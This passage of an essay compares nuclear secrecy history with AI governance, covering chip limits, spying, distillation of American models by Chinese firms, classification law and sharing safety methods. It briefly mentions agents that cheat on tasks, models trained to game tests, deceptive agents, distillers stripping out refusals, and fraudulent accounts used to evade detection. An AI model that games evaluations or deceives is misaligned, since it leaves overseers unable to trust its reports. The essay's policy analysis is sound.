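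That last claim seems too generous. Anyone who knows that a nuclear policy would fail for AI must already know the relevant facts about AI, and could often have reached the same conclusion from those facts alone. The review also covered only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so it would have missed anyone who studied that history and found nothing to recommend, though Hatz does relay the objection that there has been only one nuclear history, which nobody can rerun. The nuclear comparison is more useful for narrow questions, such as what limits a rival's speed.

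### Computing power and uranium

Kurchatov had the design of a working bomb four years before he had enough plutonium to test one. Some researchers hope that governments can control AI by restricting access to computing power, much as restricting access to plutonium limits who can build a bomb. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a handful of manufacturers.

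*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement along these lines for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

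Chips give off no radiation, so inspectors would find them harder to detect than uranium. More importantly, a better training method can partly replace chips, whereas a better bomb design did not help Soviet miners find ore. If a developer's chips would take twelve months to train a model, a published method that cuts the arithmetic by a third would let the developer finish in eight. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips because models would otherwise keep improving under any fixed limit on training.

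The research may not need many chips either. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an estimate that about half the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each took less than eight H100s' worth of computing to develop. Eight H100s is half of what the draft agreement would let anyone keep without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

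The nuclear comparison works better for ideas that developers have to test on a large scale. Engineers report that many methods do well in small experiments but disappoint in large ones, and finding out which ones still work takes a lot of computing. A lagging developer with few chips would gain a great deal from learning that a particular method had worked at full scale, even without the details. Goldschmidt valued the Smyth Report for the same reason. An AI company might therefore give away more by mentioning in an interview which of its methods worked at full scale than by publishing the mathematics of an untried one.

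Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much a shortage of chips slows AI research overall, and Scher notes that earlier studies disagree. If a follower mainly lacks chips, the most sensitive papers are those that help it use less computing or let it skip a compute-heavy test. If it mainly lacks ideas, almost any good paper could help.

### Many companies instead of one project

Truman could decide whether to release the Smyth Report because his government controlled the whole project. An AI company that withholds a method cannot stop a competitor from publishing it, so its position is much like Szilard's in 1939.

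The American lead in AI is likely to be short. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The best Chinese models were still some months behind at the end of 2026. A leak that saved the Soviet Union two months would have shortened the four-year American atomic monopoly by about four per cent, whereas one that saved a Chinese company two months would shorten a six-month lead by a third.

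Toby Ord's lesson from the Manhattan Project's leaks applies well here. According to Hatz, Ord warned against putting off safety work until shortly before a developer builds a powerful system, because rivals close behind would leave little time for it. This seems a safer conclusion than any estimate of how long a company could keep a secret, because a developer that starts safety work early loses little if its secrets last longer than expected.

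The American government could try to recreate the Manhattan Project by combining AI companies' work in a single national project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares this with continued private development under light regulation. It rates the risk of misuse as low under the national project and high under private development, because a single project could keep dangerous models from spreading. But it rates the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as high under the national project and moderate under private development. It rates the risk of losing control of the AI as high under both.

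These ratings are rough judgments, and the work favours an international halt over either arrangement. But nuclear history supports its concern about rivals. Soviet physicists were already studying a hydrogen bomb when Truman announced an American one, and within a month Stalin signed decrees to speed up their research. Other governments would be just as likely to notice if the United States took over its AI industry.

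### What could a spy steal?

The army guarded the Manhattan Project, but spies still stole its main secrets. AI companies are probably easier to steal from. Most do not put employees through anything like a government security clearance, and someone who steals from a company usually risks less than a wartime atomic spy did. Fuchs and Hall acted mainly from conviction, but an engineer at a private company might steal for money, out of patriotism, as Khan did, or out of a belief that software should be free to everyone. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

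The value of stolen research depends on where progress comes from. If progress comes from a few ideas, a spy can pass them on in a page, as Fuchs and Hall could with the news that a plutonium bomb needed implosion. If it comes mostly from using more chips and data, there is less to steal. But large projects also depend on thousands of engineering decisions, and a spy can steal records of those too. Soviet agents stole documents containing a good deal of engineering detail.

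Researchers' judgment about which experiments are worth trying should be the hardest thing for spies to steal, because it is tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union got that kind of help with uranium metal by bringing Riehl himself to Russia. AI may make this lesson out of date, because companies increasingly use AI systems to do their research, and Scher thinks such systems may eventually do most of it. Once a model has learned a good researcher's judgment, anyone who copies the model gets the judgment too.

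A finished model is also more useful to a thief than a bomb design was. Khariton's team had the American design but still needed plutonium, whereas a stolen model works for anyone with enough chips to run it. Hatz cites the view that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. But weights lose their value quickly. If followers are only six months behind, a stolen model gives the thief an advantage for months rather than decades.

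### Distillation

Unlike the Manhattan Project, AI companies sell the public access to what they build. Almost anyone with an account can use their models, and rivals can learn from the answers.

To distil a model, a developer sends it questions, keeps the useful answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They compiled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies short of chips because they pay for a difficult answer once and can use it many times.

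Distillation differs from both publication and ordinary spying, and its nearest nuclear equivalent may be the collection of fallout, which British scientists reportedly used to work out the principle of the hydrogen bomb. But fallout contains clues to how a bomb works, while a model's answers reveal its abilities and only a little about how its developer trained it. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Reuters also points out that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

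On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies said that Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and that distillation was "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies worked. They also disputed DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million, saying the figure left out the cost of the data it had obtained through distillation.

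The agencies objected to the scale of the distillation campaigns and the way the companies hid them, for example by opening accounts fraudulently. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, they recognised distillation itself as a legitimate and useful research technique. It is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

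Those accounts are hard to detect. Lawfare reports that Anthropic had earlier counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese laboratories and its Claude models, spread over 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An enthusiastic customer could easily reach the average of about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic would have to look for patterns across many accounts, because blocking the busiest ones would miss much of the distillation and annoy some of its best customers.

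China publicly dismissed the American claims the day after the agencies made them, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

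The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. KGB officers and Soviet physicists had a similar argument over who deserved credit for the bomb, and in both disputes each side had an interest in its own account. American officials would rather blame copying than admit that their chip restrictions had failed to hold China back, while Chinese developers want recognition for their own work.

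No published measurement settles the matter, and there may be no single correct share to measure. Answers from an American model are more useful to a company that already has good engineers, just as stolen papers were more useful to a country with good physicists. Distillation seems to explain how followers stay close better than how one might take the lead, because a model trained mainly on another's answers has little to learn from once it has caught up. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting the practice. That depends on detection improving faster than evasion, and Lawfare doubts that the White House's plan will frighten Chinese laboratories.

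Distillation weakens controls on chips, much as Fuchs and Hall weakened Groves's attempt to control uranium when they gave away the design of a plutonium bomb, which could be made using poorer ore. Distillation also makes withholding research less useful, because a company could stop publishing and still help its rivals by selling access to its models. A developer distilling a model chooses which answers to train on, so it can copy the model's programming skill and leave out its refusals to help with dangerous requests. In terms of the weighted sum, the recipient then saves time without adopting any safety method.

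### Publishing results without methods

An AI company can also reveal how fast it is progressing without revealing its methods. It could publish a graph of its models' improvement, or it could show its internal evidence to an outside evaluator, who would publish a conclusion but leave out whatever the company thinks would help its competitors.

The graph would show that fast progress is possible but not how to achieve it. Hiroshima similarly showed that an atomic bomb could be built, but few people could have used that information without much more work. The graph could still speed up a rival by alarming its government into spending more, as Truman's announcement about the hydrogen bomb did in Moscow. In return, outsiders would get data they could analyse for themselves.

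Readers would have to take more of the evaluator's report on trust, but they would be better off than if the company had shown its evidence to nobody. Breit's committee similarly let a few chosen readers see results that the journals held back. Competitors might infer from gaps in the report that the company had something worth hiding, as happened with the sentence Groves deleted, but they would have no earlier edition in which to find the missing material.

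Outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the company was right without knowing what it had removed. If the evidence described methods, it could save a competitor much more time than a graph of results. But a company that only wanted to protect its commercial lead would make the same cuts. The company could address that suspicion by letting the evaluator say in general terms whether the removed evidence was dangerous.

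### Is nationality a good proxy for caution?

In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked whether a finding would help the United States more than it would help a potential enemy. The Commission could sort recipients by country because governments ran all the bomb programmes. An official who applied the same test to AI would treat every American company as safe to help and every Chinese company as dangerous.

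A country can distrust a recipient because the recipient might use the technology against it, or because the recipient might be careless and cause an accident. Nationality is useful for judging the risk of hostile use, since a government can order companies on its territory to hand over a model or work for its army, but it is much less useful for judging the risk of an accident.

American companies do not all have the same reputation for safety. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American law could restrict dangerous AI, describes the written safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as incomplete but ready templates for regulators. It also cites a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong arguing that xAI's Grok 4 had no meaningful safety guardrails. Written policies and one critic's post are weak evidence of how companies behave, but an official who assumed that all American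 companies were careful would not look for such differences.

Statements of concern are no better as a guide to how careful a company is. Scher and colleagues quote Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describing advanced AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and both men run companies that are trying to build it. The accusation of distillation doesn't settle how careful the six Chinese companies are either, because a company could copy a competitor's answers and still test its own model thoroughly.

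Testing the models themselves gives only weak evidence of their developers' caution. If one of a company's models cheats on its tasks eight times as often as another, the company is unlikely to have been eight times more careful with the second. The two may differ in age, size or training. Customers also dislike agents that cheat, so even a company that didn't care about the danger to others would have a commercial reason to improve its score. It could also train a model to do well on this kind of test without making it more reliable elsewhere.

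Caution also includes decisions that model tests can't measure, such as whether a company guards its models' weights, delays a release when it finds a problem, or limits what its own staff do with a model before release. A record of such decisions, especially of those that lost the company money, would be more informative than a test score. Outsiders can see only some of these decisions, and companies with poor records have little reason to reveal the rest.

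Nationality can also mislead officials about which individuals are security risks. Hall and Greenglass, who spied for the Soviet Union, were Americans. In 1955 the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, after accusing him of communist links that it never proved. He went on to lead China's missile programme. An AI company that excluded Chinese researchers might stop a few spies, but it would also send people with valuable tacit knowledge to its competitors.

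### Classifying AI research

Some researchers have proposed treating dangerous AI research as the Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear weapon data. Mark and Scher examine whether American law would allow this. They regard the Act as a ready precedent and suggest that it may have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, since only nine states have them and no terrorist group is known to have one. But the difficulty of getting fissile material explains this at least as well. The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment produced a bomb design from published sources, but they had no plutonium to build it with.

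Mark and Scher think the First Amendment would cover academic AI research and probably commercial research too. If the government banned a paper before publication, a court would treat the ban as a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". It failed to do so in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 it did persuade a judge to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but other courts need not follow that decision. That judge also knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas a court hearing an AI case would have to act on a prediction.

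The law may give the government more power over models than over papers. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which researchers write and discuss, but probably not weights, which are instructions to a machine. The distinction comes partly from a 1990s case about an encryption program called Snuffle, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question. The distinction would be useful to the government, because a finished model usually saves a recipient more time than a description of how to train one.

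The government could also require a licence to release a model. Mark and Scher think courts would be more likely to accept licensing than secrecy if the standards were clear, decisions were prompt, applicants could appeal, and the government had to justify each refusal. Either policy would need a new law, because no existing agency has the authority to impose it, and the Supreme Court now expects Congress to delegate decisions this important explicitly.

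Ordinary rulemaking would be too slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a draft rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. Together these steps can take eight months, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments, and the nearest Chinese company may be only six months behind. Congress could exempt an AI agency from these procedures, but they let outsiders point out mistakes, and a secrecy agency with fewer critics would be more likely to repeat the Atomic Energy Commission's abuses.

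Even a fast agency would have to decide what to classify. Restricted Data covered a fairly definite subject, atomic weapons and fissile material, yet McMahon's committee still gave up trying to separate basic science from technical information. Research that makes AI more capable overlaps with ordinary work in statistics, software and chip design, and much of it has commercial uses. Classifying such research by default would criminalise people who did not know their work was secret. A narrow list of especially dangerous results would be easier to defend in court, but officials would have to recognise those results before anyone published them.

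An American law would not cover researchers in other countries, so Scher considers how governments might check compliance with a worldwide ban. The proposal lists 28 possible methods, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and inspectors stationed at AI companies. Tens of thousands of people may have the relevant skills, which is few enough to make some monitoring practical. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce work on frontier AI to 1–10 per cent of its former level, mostly because people obey laws and investors avoid illegal projects, but calls the figure speculative.

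The Acheson-Lilienthal board rejected a similar system in 1946, partly because inspectors would have to know as much as the people they were inspecting. AI could ease that problem by reading a company's code and reporting only suspected violations, without showing trade secrets to a foreign inspector. Governments would then have to trust the AI, and each might suspect the others of tampering with it. Scher also leaves open which research to ban, so the proposal still faces the problem of definition that McMahon's committee failed to solve.

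### Sharing safety methods with rivals

Permissive action links have led some researchers to ask which AI safety methods a country should want its rivals to have. Ding's distinction between simple ideas and complex methods seems useful for answering this. A company can explain in a sentence that it removed material on cyberattacks from its training data, and any other developer can try the same. Sharing an idea like this requires about as much trust as McNaughton's speech on coded locks did.

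Safety methods are easier to share for AI than for nuclear weapons. Pakistan feared that an American lock for its warheads might contain a hidden switch, and having the lock fitted would have let foreigners learn about the warheads. A Chinese developer that reads an American paper on catching deceptive agents can write its own code and test it on its own model without showing either to Americans. Publication should therefore be enough to share many AI methods whose nuclear equivalents would have required a visit from an engineer.

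Other methods may depend on practical details that papers leave out, such as how to tell a real warning from a false alarm. Engineers would have to work together to share these details, and they might also pass on research habits that speed up a rival's work. Hecker saw this happen with the Chinese weapon laboratories. The danger could be greater with AI, because a method that makes an agent more reliable usually also makes it more useful.

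Safety methods might also encourage recklessness. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase total risk, because developers respond by deploying less mature systems sooner. The same objection applied to coded locks on nuclear weapons. This objection is a reason to consider what a recipient would do with a safer system, but not a reason to reject all sharing, since it would count equally against a developer improving its own safety.

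China might also distrust the offer. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, concluded from the failure of the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. If the United States offered safety methods on condition that China accept limits on its chips, Chinese officials could easily see the offer as an attempt to lock in an American advantage. An unconditional offer would avoid this objection, and the United States would give up little by sharing methods that American companies were going to publish anyway.

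The dispute over distillation is a more immediate obstacle. The Cox Report's accusations of theft ended the exchange between American and Chinese weapon laboratories. An American company that sent engineers to discuss safety with Moonshot today would be helping a firm that three security agencies have accused of taking its competitors' work. The company would probably need political approval first, as Los Alamos did in 1994, and would be wise to get it in writing.
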